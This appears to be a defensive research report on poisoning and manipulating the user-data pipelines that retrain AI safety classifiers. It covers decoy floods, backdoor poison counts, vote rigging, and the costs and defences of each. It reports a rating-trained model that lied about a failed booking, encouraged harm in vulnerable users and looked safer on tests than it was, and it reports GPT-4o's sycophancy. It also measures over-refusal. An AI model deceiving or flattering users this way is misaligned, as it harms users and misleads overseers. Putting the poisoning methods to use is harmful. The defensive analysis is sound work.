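In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data and then left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

The researchers also retrained a detector every week, using its own predictions as labels instead of new human ones. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the false negative rate from 4% to 0.3%. It worked because most new jailbreaks resembled slightly older ones. For less familiar attacks, they built a monitor that separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it came with, attaches it to other harmful questions and checks whether a chat model answers them. The monitor missed more jailbreaks overall than the retrained detector but caught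 some new kinds that the detector missed.

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector or try to evade it. They also simulated part of the timeline using votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. Their study therefore shows that attacks change over time, but not that a new classifier causes the change.

Attackers can switch to prompts that safety classifiers miss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety classifiers on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. The best classifier on the public prompts, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% accuracy to 33.8% on the new ones. Another, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, lost only 6.5 percentage points. If some classifiers had been trained on the public prompts, their inflated scores on those prompts would exaggerate the drop.

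*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) provides the strongest evidence against an escalating contest between attackers and defenders. The researchers collected more than two million conversations and used WildChat to study changes over time. Users' messages did not become more toxic or more complex. The models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. The researchers conclude that ordinary users rarely invent sophisticated attacks, so defenders can get ahead.

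But they counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak only if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic, so a polite request for malware would not count. Their measures also would not reveal a shift from style A to an equally simple style B, and the worked example depends only on that kind of shift.

A better defence can also keep its advantage when people look for gaps. In Anthropic's tests, red-teamers found about one high-risk vulnerability per 198,000 queries to its newer classifier system, compared with one per 53,000 for the previous generation. The newer system would have refused only 0.05% of production traffic, measured in a "shadow deployment", which tests a system on live traffic without letting it block anything. Users therefore couldn't react to refusals, and the traffic might change once the system starts blocking queries.

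These studies show that attacks change and that classifiers can fail badly on unfamiliar ones. None followed the same attackers before and after a release, so the claim that closing one gap sends them to another is still an inference.

### Decoys that use up the labelling budget

If an attacker sends enough borderline text, the company may use its labeling capacity on that text and overlook a real attack. This decoy works even if reviewers label every example correctly.

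Suppose a company labels 1,000 of the conversations with middling scores each week. Normally 5,000 conversations get such scores, and 50 of them use a new jailbreak, so reviewers see about ten examples of it. If an attacker adds 20,000 decoys with similar scores, reviewers will see about two.

*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, warns that choosing the most uncertain examples to label "plays right into the adversary's hands". It recommends picking a selection method at random from several at each labelling step. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) tested such a mixed strategy against an attacker who tried to disrupt active learning.

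In the example, the company could use half of its labels on a random sample of all its traffic. If it has ten million conversations a week, 20,000 decoys would make up only 0.2% of that sample, so they could waste little more than half the budget. OpenAI's 2022 mix of random, high-score and uncertainty sampling should offer some of the same protection, although OpenAI did not present it as a defence against decoys.

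Once reviewers have labelled enough decoys and the classifier is retrained on them, it should score similar text with confidence, and uncertainty sampling will stop choosing that text. The attacker then has to find new borderline text, perhaps by watching which messages the company blocks. A flood therefore takes continuing effort, which makes it more plausible for an organised group than for a curious individual.

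Research on older classifiers shows that active learning is vulnerable to decoy floods, but the idea that attackers use them against chat companies is an inference. A company that sees a sudden rise in borderline text should also consider innocent causes, such as a popular game or a badly configured program.

### Refusals that drive harmless users away

A strict classifier could increase the share of attacks in the data used to train the next one, if harmless users leave after a refusal and attackers keep trying. The next classifier may then treat the whole subject as more suspicious, refuse more harmless requests and drive away more people.

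Suppose a service has 900 harmless conversations and 100 harmful ones about drugs each month. Its classifier wrongly refuses 30% of the harmless ones, and a third of those users don't come back, so the service loses 10% of its harmless conversations each month. After five months, about 531 harmless conversations a month remain, and the harmful share has risen from 10% to 16% even though the number of harmful conversations is still 100.

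Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured the first step in this process by estimating how refusals affect whether users send another message. A chat model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, and Kireyev used this variation to make the estimates for 15 models in two public collections of conversations. In 7 of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

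Users of one model, Koala-13b, were 21 percentage points less likely to continue the conversation after a refusal, but most of that difference came from what they had asked. When Kireyev compared similar requests, the difference fell to 3 points.

The reaction to a refusal also depends on the users. For GPT-4o, refusals led to a drop of 7.6 points in a sample of general traffic but 2.9 points in a sample chosen to include more risky requests. In a GPT-3.5 sample with many repeat users, 78% of the non-empty messages after a refusal repeated or escalated the refused request. Jailbreak tactics appeared in 17.3% of these messages, compared with 4.6% of messages after the model had complied. This is consistent with refusals discouraging casual users more than persistent ones.

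However, Kireyev measured only whether the same conversation continued. Someone who stops after a refusal may return the next day, and many users of these research platforms are enthusiasts or testers. Han and colleagues provide some evidence about longer-term use of Meta AI. When the share of thumbs-down ratings on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 7% lower. This is a correlation, and the ratings covered disappointing answers of all kinds, not just refusals.

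*Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) models the later steps. In its theory, groups of users choose between services according to how well each one works for them, and each service retrains on data from the users it has. In a chat service, this process could leave harmless users who ask about sensitive subjects out of the training data. The data could also lose attackers if strict safeguards sent them to a less protected model.

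Researchers have shown that refusals can end conversations, but the rest of the loop is inferred. A company can test for the loop by tracking whether wrongly refused users return, and by keeping harmless examples from before the classifier became stricter. It can also change how the model refuses. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), users reacted least negatively to partial compliance and consistently reacted most negatively to direct refusals.

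### Ratings that reward pleasing answers

Honest ratings can create a loop too. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic (too eager to agree with users and please them). The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers and had probably made the problem worse. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an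 experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests before its release. The company also gave it to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers and usage with those of other users. The trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. The user trial was a weak check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that had helped train the model.

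OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good.

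OpenAI reversed the update before users' ratings of the new model could shape many further releases. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what could happen over several rounds. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it with KTO on those users' ratings, and repeated the process with the new version.

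The model learned harmful ways to earn good ratings within a few rounds. When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded, since they couldn't see the error. In conversations that resembled therapy, it encouraged drug use and violence if the user seemed likely to reward this. Even when only 2% of the simulated therapy users were easy to influence this way, the model learned to recognise them and behaved normally with almost everyone else. Training on ratings had therefore produced something like a back door without an attacker.

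Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data did not reliably solve the problem. When another model did the filtering, the booking assistant stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, so the model could appear safer than it was.

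The researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful answers in certain situations, so the experiment can't show how often real users would do so. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined real people's choices between answers. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the preferred answer was more agreeable 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time, a gap of 8.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. When the user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the gap grew to 23.4 points.

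Annotators in another dataset, Community Alignment, slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims, by 2.3 points. The two datasets differ in their questions as well as their raters, but the comparison suggests that a company can reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing who judges the answers and what it asks them to consider. Giving ratings less weight can also help. In Han and colleagues' live test, a smaller weight on hearts still produced 9.7% more hearts, and the helpfulness score fell by 4% instead of 16%.

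Ratings are only one source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference tuning, the models were already at least 92% as sycophantic as they were after it. Preference tuning raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different types of sycophancy appear at different stages of training. After their initial training on large amounts of text, models already deferred to a claim in the question. The habit of dropping a correct answer when the user objected mostly appeared during later training.

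Neither study retrained a model on its own users' ratings over successive releases, so neither contradicts Williams and colleagues' result. Taken together, the evidence suggests that ratings often strengthen an existing tendency. Researchers have demonstrated the full loop with simulated users, and Meta's test shows one round of it with real users. It is still an inference that the effect would keep building over many commercial releases.

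## Estimating and limiting what hostile accounts can contribute

An attacker can send a chatbot as many conversations as time and money allow, but only those that reach the training set can change the next model. A company can estimate how many will get there:

training examples placed = conversations sent × chance of selection × examples generated from each

The company controls the second and third numbers, and its choice of sampling method can make an attack hundreds of times easier or harder.

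### How many conversations an attack takes

Suppose a company has 100 million conversations and can label 20,000. It draws 10,000 at random from all its traffic and another 10,000 from the 200,000 conversations with the highest harm scores. An ordinary conversation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, and a high-scoring one has a 1 in 20 chance. If each selected conversation becomes one training example, an attacker needs about 1,000,000 ordinary conversations to place 100 examples, but only about 2,000 high-scoring ones.

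A million conversations would be 1% of all the company's traffic and hard to hide. One person could send two thousand with a simple program, but messages that score high for harm can also get an account banned.

If the company accepts at most two examples per account, the attacker needs at least 50 accounts to place 100 examples. The real number is probably higher because selection is random. Suppose 50 accounts each send 40 high-scoring conversations, and the company selects an average of two per account before applying the limit. It will select fewer than two from some accounts and discard the surplus from others, so only about 74 examples get through. To place 100, the attacker would need about 68 such accounts, or more conversations from each account.

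Generating variants of logged jailbreaks reduces the number an attacker needs. In the rapid response experiment by Huang and colleagues, each logged jailbreak became about 3.3 training examples. At that rate, an attacker could contribute 100 examples with only 30 selected jailbreaks, or 600 high-scoring conversations. If the cap counted only jailbreaks, 15 accounts would be enough. The cap should therefore count the variants too, even if the company also screens jailbreaks for hidden instructions.

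Attackers usually face other obstacles besides selection. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment on a public web page would end up in a model's training data. Comment sections appeared on 3.4% of pages. In simulations, 71.9% of comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of those then passed the quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13%, so placing 250 documents would take comments on roughly 190,000 pages.

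A company can divide its own pipeline into stages in the same way. An attacker passes the first stage, permission to train, by leaving the training setting on. If each conversation then has a 1 in 20 chance of being selected and reviewers reject nine in ten hostile examples, 1 in 200 gets through, so an attacker needs 20,000 conversations to place 100 examples. That would be a tenth of the high-scoring group, which reviewers should notice. To check its estimates, the company can send harmless test conversations from ordinary accounts and count how many reach the training set.

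### How many poisoned examples change a model

Whether 100 poisoned examples are enough depends partly on whether an attack needs a certain number of them or a certain share of the data. Most of the evidence suggests that it needs a certain number. If it needs a share instead, a company can protect itself by adding clean data.

The largest study is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted a back door that made the models write gibberish. The back door worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the largest models, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean data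 as the smallest.

The researchers also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B with a back door that made it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

Later fine-tuning experiments mostly agree, but the number needed varies widely. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, Tan, Huang and Li (2025) planted a back door that made models agree to harmful requests. About 50 examples were enough, whether the training set had 1,000 or 10,000. After agreeing, some models gave harmful answers, while GPT-3.5 tended to stop there.

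In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI agent secretly take a harmful action. In 161 training runs, no attack with fewer than 750 poisoned examples worked, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Attacks began to succeed often at about 1,000 examples.

At the other extreme, *PoisonForge* (2026) reports that an attack using only ten poisoned examples biased models' answers on one type of task, with an average success rate of 38.8% across 12 models. Those ten examples were 1% of the training set, so this result could reflect either their number or their share.

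The table converts these numbers into the effort an attacker using high-scoring conversations would need in the worked example. The last column gives the minimum if each account is capped at two examples.

| Study and effect | Poisoned examples | Conversations | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PoisonForge*: biased answers on one type of task | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| Tan and colleagues: agreeing to harmful requests | About 50 | 1,000 | 25 |
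| *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs*: writing gibberish | 250 | 5,000 | 125 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues: a hidden harmful action | About 1,000 | 20,000 | 500 |

The table overstates what an attacker could do through chat, because the attacker in these experiments controlled the whole training example, including the answer, whereas a chat user normally controls only the prompt. If a trained annotator wrote the answer, most of these attacks would fail no matter how many conversations the attacker sent.

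The attack by Huang and colleagues is more realistic for a safety classifier because it needed only prompts. An attacker would need about 360 high-scoring conversations to produce the 18 submissions it used. Such poisoning caused false positives and also made the classifier miss up to 96% of jailbreaks that contained a feature the attacker had chosen.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding clean data can make an attack more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user with a particular name. A second copy of the model, trained only on these lists, still answered in English. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt contained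 the chosen name, and never for other names.

Their explanation is that the poisoned examples alone don't show the model how the name relates to the answers, since every example contains both the name and the number task. The clean examples have the same task without the name, and the model learns from this contrast to connect the name with the hidden behaviour.

The effect also appeared in a small handwritten-digit classifier, which is closer to a safety classifier. The researchers mislabelled 500 images that had a white patch in the corner. At first, the classifier made the intended mistake on 9.8% of other digits with a patch. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without patches, it made the mistake on 60.5%.

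Attackers still need a minimum number of poisoned examples to have much effect. In a test that trained a model to adopt a 19th-century persona when triggered, 600 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones led the model to use the persona in 77.3% of its answers to triggering prompts. With 100 poisoned examples and the same total amount of data, it did so in 7.7%.

Clean data can either help or hinder the attacker. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) found that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack, but only if the defender has enough trusted data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, clean examples had their strongest effect when they closely matched the poisoned ones, and unrelated data weakened the attack. A company can't easily tell whether the clean data it adds resembles the poisoned examples, because it doesn't know what the attacker has planted.

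For the same reason, a suspicious batch of conversations could look harmless if a company trains a test model on that batch alone. The company should also train a test model on the batch mixed with its normal data.

### From pretraining to safety tuning

The finding about 250 documents came from pretraining, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. User conversations usually enter later, during fine-tuning or preference tuning, so the finding doesn't directly show how many conversations an attacker needs. The researchers also did not put those models through realistic safety training afterwards. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the back door.

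Two later studies tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive clean fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, or about 500,000 documents, and then trained the models to work as agents. The hidden command survived three stages of clean training. In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, it appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of prompts with one type of cue and 10.5% with another. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the 10.5% figure fell to 1.4% in a single training run. So although 250 documents may be enough to make a model produce gibberish, 2,500 barely produced this more complicated behaviour.

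Graf and colleagues poisoned models to prefer one company over another. Clean fine-tuning removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more vulnerable. The difference may come from what each group planted, since ordinary fine-tuning data probably affects a general preference more than a response to one unusual cue.

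Safety tuning can weaken the effect of poisoned data from earlier training stages, but it can't be relied on to eliminate that effect. If the safety data itself is poisoned, there may be no later stage to weaken the effect.

None of these experiments attacked a live product through its users. Organised groups of spammers have submitted false labels to Gmail on a large scale, but Google has not said whether they succeeded. A company that discovered a successful attack on its chat model would have little reason to publicise it, so a lack of public cases would be weak evidence of safety.

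### Rigged votes and coordinated accounts

Public leaderboards face a similar threat from coordinated accounts. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of people who don't know which model wrote which answer. Two research groups simulated attacks on it offline, using about 1.7 million real votes.

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), moving a highly ranked model by one place usually took fewer than 1,000 votes. The attacker could recognise the target model's answers with about 95% accuracy, but had to wait until the site happened to select that model. Moving the fifth-placed model to the top took 3,127 votes but about 206,000 conversations, mostly because the chance of selection was low, as in the reach calculation.

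Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a more efficient attack. Chatbot Arena calculates all its scores together, so a vote between two other models can also affect the rank of the model the attacker wants to promote. In an idealised test with 20,000 rigged votes, an attacker who voted on every pair of models shown raised the target model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who voted only when the target appeared. Adding 100,000 honest votes reduced the gain by about one place.

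Both groups tested a check that flags accounts whose votes differ from normal users' votes. It caught careless attackers but missed those who voted in line with the public ranking whenever the target model wasn't involved. Min and colleagues found that when attackers made about 20% of their votes normal, the detection rate fell to 20% and the attack kept more than 85% of its effect.

One way to catch an attacker who copies the ranking is to publish a slightly altered version. Honest users vote on what they see in the answers, but the attacker's votes follow the altered ranking, so they stand out. However, this makes the published ranking less accurate.

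Checking each account also works less well if the attacker spreads the votes over many accounts. Min and colleagues therefore tried discarding individual votes that contradicted the models' past results, regardless of which account cast them. Even with the strictest filter, their two best attacks raised the target model by six or seven places, compared with nine or ten with the loosest.

Attackers can also make accounts take turns, so that none is very active. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) simulates 2,000 accounts that do this among 20,000 normal ones. Normal accounts are equally active whether or not a campaign is under way, but coordinated accounts appear only during campaigns. The proposed method detects manipulation from both the distortion in the overall results and the reuse of accounts. A chat company could similarly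 check whether the accounts behind a sudden change in ratings also took part in earlier ones.

Chatbot Arena said in January 2025 that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. By then it had some protections, including bot detection and limits on how often people could vote, and was adding a login. Every accepted vote counts toward a leaderboard, whereas a company can choose which ratings to include in its training data. But both leaderboards and training data depend on telling independent users apart from one user with many accounts.

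### Limits and how attackers get round them

Every limit on hostile contributions has a way round it, and most have a cost for honest users.

Attackers usually get around a cap by opening more accounts. To enforce the cap, the company needs a random code for each account, as it does for per-user differential privacy. The cap has little effect on honest users because few of them have more than two conversations worth labelling.

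Requiring accounts to be old or paid makes each one more expensive. The first leaderboard study gives a formula for an attacker's costs, which fits training data too once the cost of identifying models is removed:

cost = accounts × price per account + conversations × price per conversation

Suppose each conversation costs one cent and the attacker uses the 68 accounts from the worked example, with 40 conversations each. If a free account costs 50 cents to set up, the attack costs about $61. With a $20 subscription for each account, it costs about $1,390, which would deter a casual attacker but not a competitor with a marketing budget. An attacker could also steal established accounts or open new ones and wait for them to age. If the company excluded new and free accounts, it would lose many genuine jailbreaks, since people who fear a ban may use throwaway accounts. Requiring extra human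 review for those accounts makes more sense than ignoring them.

Clustering near-duplicates lets a company count 100 versions of the same message as one example. An attacker can evade this with little effort by having a language model reword each version. However, poisoned examples usually need something in common, such as a subject, a name or a cue, or the model being trained won't learn the association. Clustering by subject may reveal this even when the wording differs. It will also flag bursts of genuine interest, such as questions about a product recall, so a person needs to review each cluster before the company deletes it.

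A delay between collecting conversations and training on them gives the company time to spot linked accounts and receive complaints. It can then remove everything that banned accounts contributed. But patient attackers can behave well until the delay is over. A two-month delay would also defeat the purpose of rapid response and conflict with promises to delete some chats within 30 days. The company could apply the delay to routine retraining but not to new jailbreaks that staff have confirmed.

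Trusted labellers stop the attacker from controlling the label, but clean-label attacks remain possible because the attacker still chooses the text. Labellers can also be hostile. Tan and colleagues consider an attacker who works as a contractor or annotator, and the researchers who found that 250 documents were enough also warn that attackers could infiltrate contractors. A company can include examples with known answers in each labeller's work and have a second person check the labels that would change the classifier most. These checks don't depend on users' own labels to establish what is normal, unlike the troll filter that Ju and colleagues tested.

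A company can block the most direct attack on preference tuning by ignoring users' labels and ratings. If ratings still influence which conversations reviewers see, an attacker can use them to make particular conversations more likely to be selected. Safety training would probably lose little without users' ratings, because annotators' labels worked much better in the BlenderBot experiments. Training for general helpfulness would lose useful evidence about what people like.

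These limits work better together. If reviewers discard nine in ten hostile examples and the cap applies before review, placing 100 examples takes at least 500 accounts instead of 50. The larger group is also easier to detect, because with 500 accounts it is more likely that some share a payment method, a device or a pattern of activity.

### What differential privacy guarantees against a group

Caps and reviews rely on the company recognising accounts or hostile text. Differential privacy limits every user's influence equally, without the company having to recognise which users are hostile, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of hostile users grows.

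With per-user protection at level ε, changing one user's data can multiply the probability of any training result by at most e^ε, ignoring the small allowance δ. Changing a second user's data can multiply it by e^ε again. For k users, the bound is

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

where D and D′ differ in the data of k users. The allowance δ also grows with k. The table shows the largest possible factor.

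| Hostile accounts | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 2.7 | About 22,000 |
| 50 | About 148 | About 5 × 10²¹ |

Suppose training on clean data has a 1% chance of producing a classifier that misses a certain jailbreak. With ε = 0.1, ten hostile accounts can raise this to at most 2.7%. With ε = 1, the bound for ten accounts is far above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also exceeds 100% for 50 accounts at ε = 0.1.

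An attack may still fail when the guarantee is weak. The bound covers the worst possible data and training result, and a real attack may do much less damage. The noise and the limit on each user's influence can make poisoning harder even when the bound is useless.

Under per-example protection, k is the number of hostile examples instead of accounts, so without a cap one account could supply all ten.

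A guarantee at ε = 0.1 is also much stricter than VaultGemma's and would require a lot of noise, so the classifier would learn very little even from ten honest users who had all encountered the same new jailbreak.

### Training separate classifiers that vote

Another method with a mathematical guarantee is to divide the users into groups, train a separate classifier on each group's data and let the classifiers vote. Each account belongs to only one group, so it can affect only one vote.

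Suppose a company trains 101 classifiers, and for one message 80 vote "harmful" and 21 vote "harmless". An attacker who wants the message to pass must change at least 30 votes, which would make the result 51 to 50 for "harmless". Since each account affects only one classifier, the attacker needs at least 30 accounts in different groups. The company can guarantee this without knowing which accounts are hostile or what they submitted.

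The guarantee requires a fixed rule for assigning accounts to groups, such as one based on each account's random code. If a new account could change other accounts' groups, it could affect more than one classifier. The guarantee also varies by message because it depends on the margin of the vote. If the vote were 52 to 49, changing two votes would reverse the result.

In the worked example, each classifier would train on about 200 of the 20,000 labelled conversations. Fifty hostile accounts, assigned at random, would reach about 40 of the 101 groups. That is more than 30, so the guarantee for the 80–21 vote would no longer hold. But most of the affected classifiers would have only one or two hostile examples in their training data, probably too few to create a back door, so the protection may be better in practice than the guarantee.

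The main disadvantage is that honest evidence is divided too. If only five people have tried a new jailbreak, at most five classifiers will be trained on it, and the other 96 can outvote them. A classifier trained on 200 conversations is also weak. The company can give every classifier the same large set of trusted examples and divide only the user data, but any poison in the shared set would affect all the votes.

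Running 101 classifiers on every message also takes a lot of computation. A company could instead use their votes to label a trusted collection of messages, then train one classifier on those labels. This takes less computation to run, but the guarantee covers the labels, not the final classifier's decisions. Voting may therefore be most useful for checking labels before training. If classifiers trained on different groups of users disagree sharply about a subject, a person should look at the examples.

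### Replacing user conversations with generated examples

A company can avoid most of these problems by training on examples that users didn't write. Anthropic trained its Constitutional Classifiers this way, using generated examples, and then checked them on real conversations. In a 2025 test, the classifiers reduced the success rate of generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. On a sample of real traffic, they increased the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points.

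These results show that generated data can produce a good classifier in a well-defined area, such as chemical and biological weapons, but not that it would work as well for harassment or self-harm, where the meaning of a message depends more on slang and circumstances. Adding real conversations to the training data for OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier greatly improved its performance on self-harm. Today's language models write more realistic examples than those of 2022, so adding real conversations may now help less.

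Generated examples protect a company from poisoning only if they replace user data. Suppose an attacker wrote 100 of the company's 10,000 real examples. Adding 90,000 generated examples leaves all 100 in place, and may do little to weaken them if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. Replacing half of the real examples with generated ones would remove about 50 of the attacker's.

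Users can still influence the generated data indirectly. Rapid response generates its variants from a user's jailbreak. The model that writes the examples may also have trained on user conversations, and it can pass on a hidden bias even through text that looks harmless, such as the number lists in *Homeopathic Learning*. That type of transfer seems to require the two models to share a starting point, so using an unrelated generator should help. But *Phantom Transfer* describes poisoned data generated by Google's Gemma 3 that affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1, so an unrelated generator may not help against every attack.

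For most safety classifiers, a sensible compromise is to generate the bulk of the training examples and use real conversations to find gaps. When reviewers see a new tactic in a user's conversation, they can describe it in their own words and generate examples from that description. An attacker can still draw attention to a subject but has much less control over the training text. A random sample of real traffic remains useful for measuring false positives and setting thresholds, and is hard to manipulate. In the worked example, an attacker would have to send about a million conversations to supply 1% of the sample.

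## Testing an updated safeguard before release

Some poisoned examples will get past account limits and reviewers, so a company also has to test each retrained classifier before relying on it. Overall error rates are a poor way to detect an attack that targets a single topic.

### Why the average misses a targeted attack

Imagine that questions about tenancy law make up 0.1% of a service's harmless traffic, and that the old classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations on any subject. An attacker poisons the next version so that it flags 98% of the tenancy questions, the rate Huang and colleagues reached for professional law, and treats everything else as before. The new overall false positive rate is

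0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 98% ≈ 1.10%

In a random sample of 10,000 harmless conversations, the old version would flag about 100 and the new one about 110. The standard error, which measures how much the flag rate varies by chance between samples, is √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000), or about 0.10 percentage points. The attack raises the overall rate by about one standard error, so the rise could easily be mistaken for chance variation. With 100,000 conversations, the rise would be about three standard errors, but the company would learn only that the new version flags slightly more harmless conversations.

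A test of 200 harmless tenancy questions would make the failure clear, because the old version of the safeguard would flag about 2 of them and the new one about 196. Even 20 questions would be enough to reveal a failure this large.

An average across all sessions can hide a safeguard's effect on one subject. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its first biology classifier blocked almost all biology queries, a result the company had chosen. Yet more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, according to an Anthropic statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

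### A test set that users can't influence

If a company takes its test examples from the same labelled logs as its training data, both will contain poisoned examples. The new classifier would then be marked correct for flagging tenancy questions falsely labelled "harmful", and the attack would raise its score. Staff or contractors should therefore write the test set, and users' ratings and reports should not affect its labels. Anthropic took a similar precaution with the training data for its Constitutional Classifiers by getting the pool of harmless examples from outside contractors instead of production traffic.

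Invented questions are tidier than real ones, so the company also needs a random sample of real conversations, labelled by staff, to measure the safeguard's overall error rate. An attacker might learn what the test covers by getting hired as a contractor, or by looking up the questions if they come from public exams. Keeping part of the test set secret and regularly replacing some of it makes this harder.

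### Tests by subject, language, format and name

The company needs 100,000 questions to cover 500 subjects with 200 questions each. A language model can write them, but checking them by hand at ten seconds each takes about 280 hours. The company does most of this work only once, because later releases can reuse the questions.

Testing across languages and formats takes less writing, since software can translate or convert the same questions. Format can affect what a classifier flags. After Huang and colleagues poisoned a classifier, it flagged every test question in JSON, a data format that programs use, but only about 1% of the same questions in plain text. To test named organisations, the company can write 200 harmless questions with a gap for the name, then insert each of 500 names.

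The same substitutions can reveal a back door that makes the classifier miss harmful requests. The company takes harmful requests that the classifier catches, adds each name or format, and checks that the classifier still catches them. An attacker can avoid this test by choosing a cue that isn't on the list, or a combination of cues, such as tenancy law in one language.

Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If the underlying false positive rate is 1%, about one group in 1,000 will have eight or more flags out of 200 by chance. With 500 groups, an alarm set at eight flags would go off by mistake in about every second release, which staff can handle. An attacker who raised the rate on a subject to 3% would stay below that alarm about three times in four. The test still limits the damage in those cases, because an attacker who wants a rival's customers turned away gains little from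 a 3% rate.

The company should test each safeguard separately as well as together. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a combination of model refusals, safety classifiers and later offline detection. If the classifier starts to miss a type of request that the chat model still refuses, a test of the whole system will not show the change. OpenAI has also trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust to users flagged as potentially high risk, so some tests need to run from a flagged account.

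### Comparing verdicts one by one

Comparing the old and new versions on the same conversations removes much of the noise. Suppose that, in a sample of 10,000 conversations, the new version flags 50 that the old one passed and passes 40 that the old one flagged. The total number of flags rises by only ten, but ten of the 50 newly flagged conversations are about tenancy law, which accounts for 0.1% of the sample. Someone who reads all 50 will see the pattern within an hour.

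*One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a check of this kind for learned world models, which predict how an environment changes. The check lists newly failing tests alongside the change in average accuracy. Each new failure counts as a reason to look closer, not as proof of a fault. Each test is also run under several configurations, because one result can depend on an incidental detail. A company could do the same by rewording each question a few times.

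A patient attacker could make every release only slightly worse than the last, so the company should compare each new version with a trusted older version as well as the previous one.

### Subjects nobody thought to test

A list of 500 subjects includes only those its writers thought of, and they might have left out tenancy law. The company can instead run the old and new versions on a million stored harmless conversations, collect those whose verdict changed, and use software to group them by meaning. The new version would flag about 970 more tenancy questions than the old one, enough to form an obvious group even if nobody had thought of the subject.

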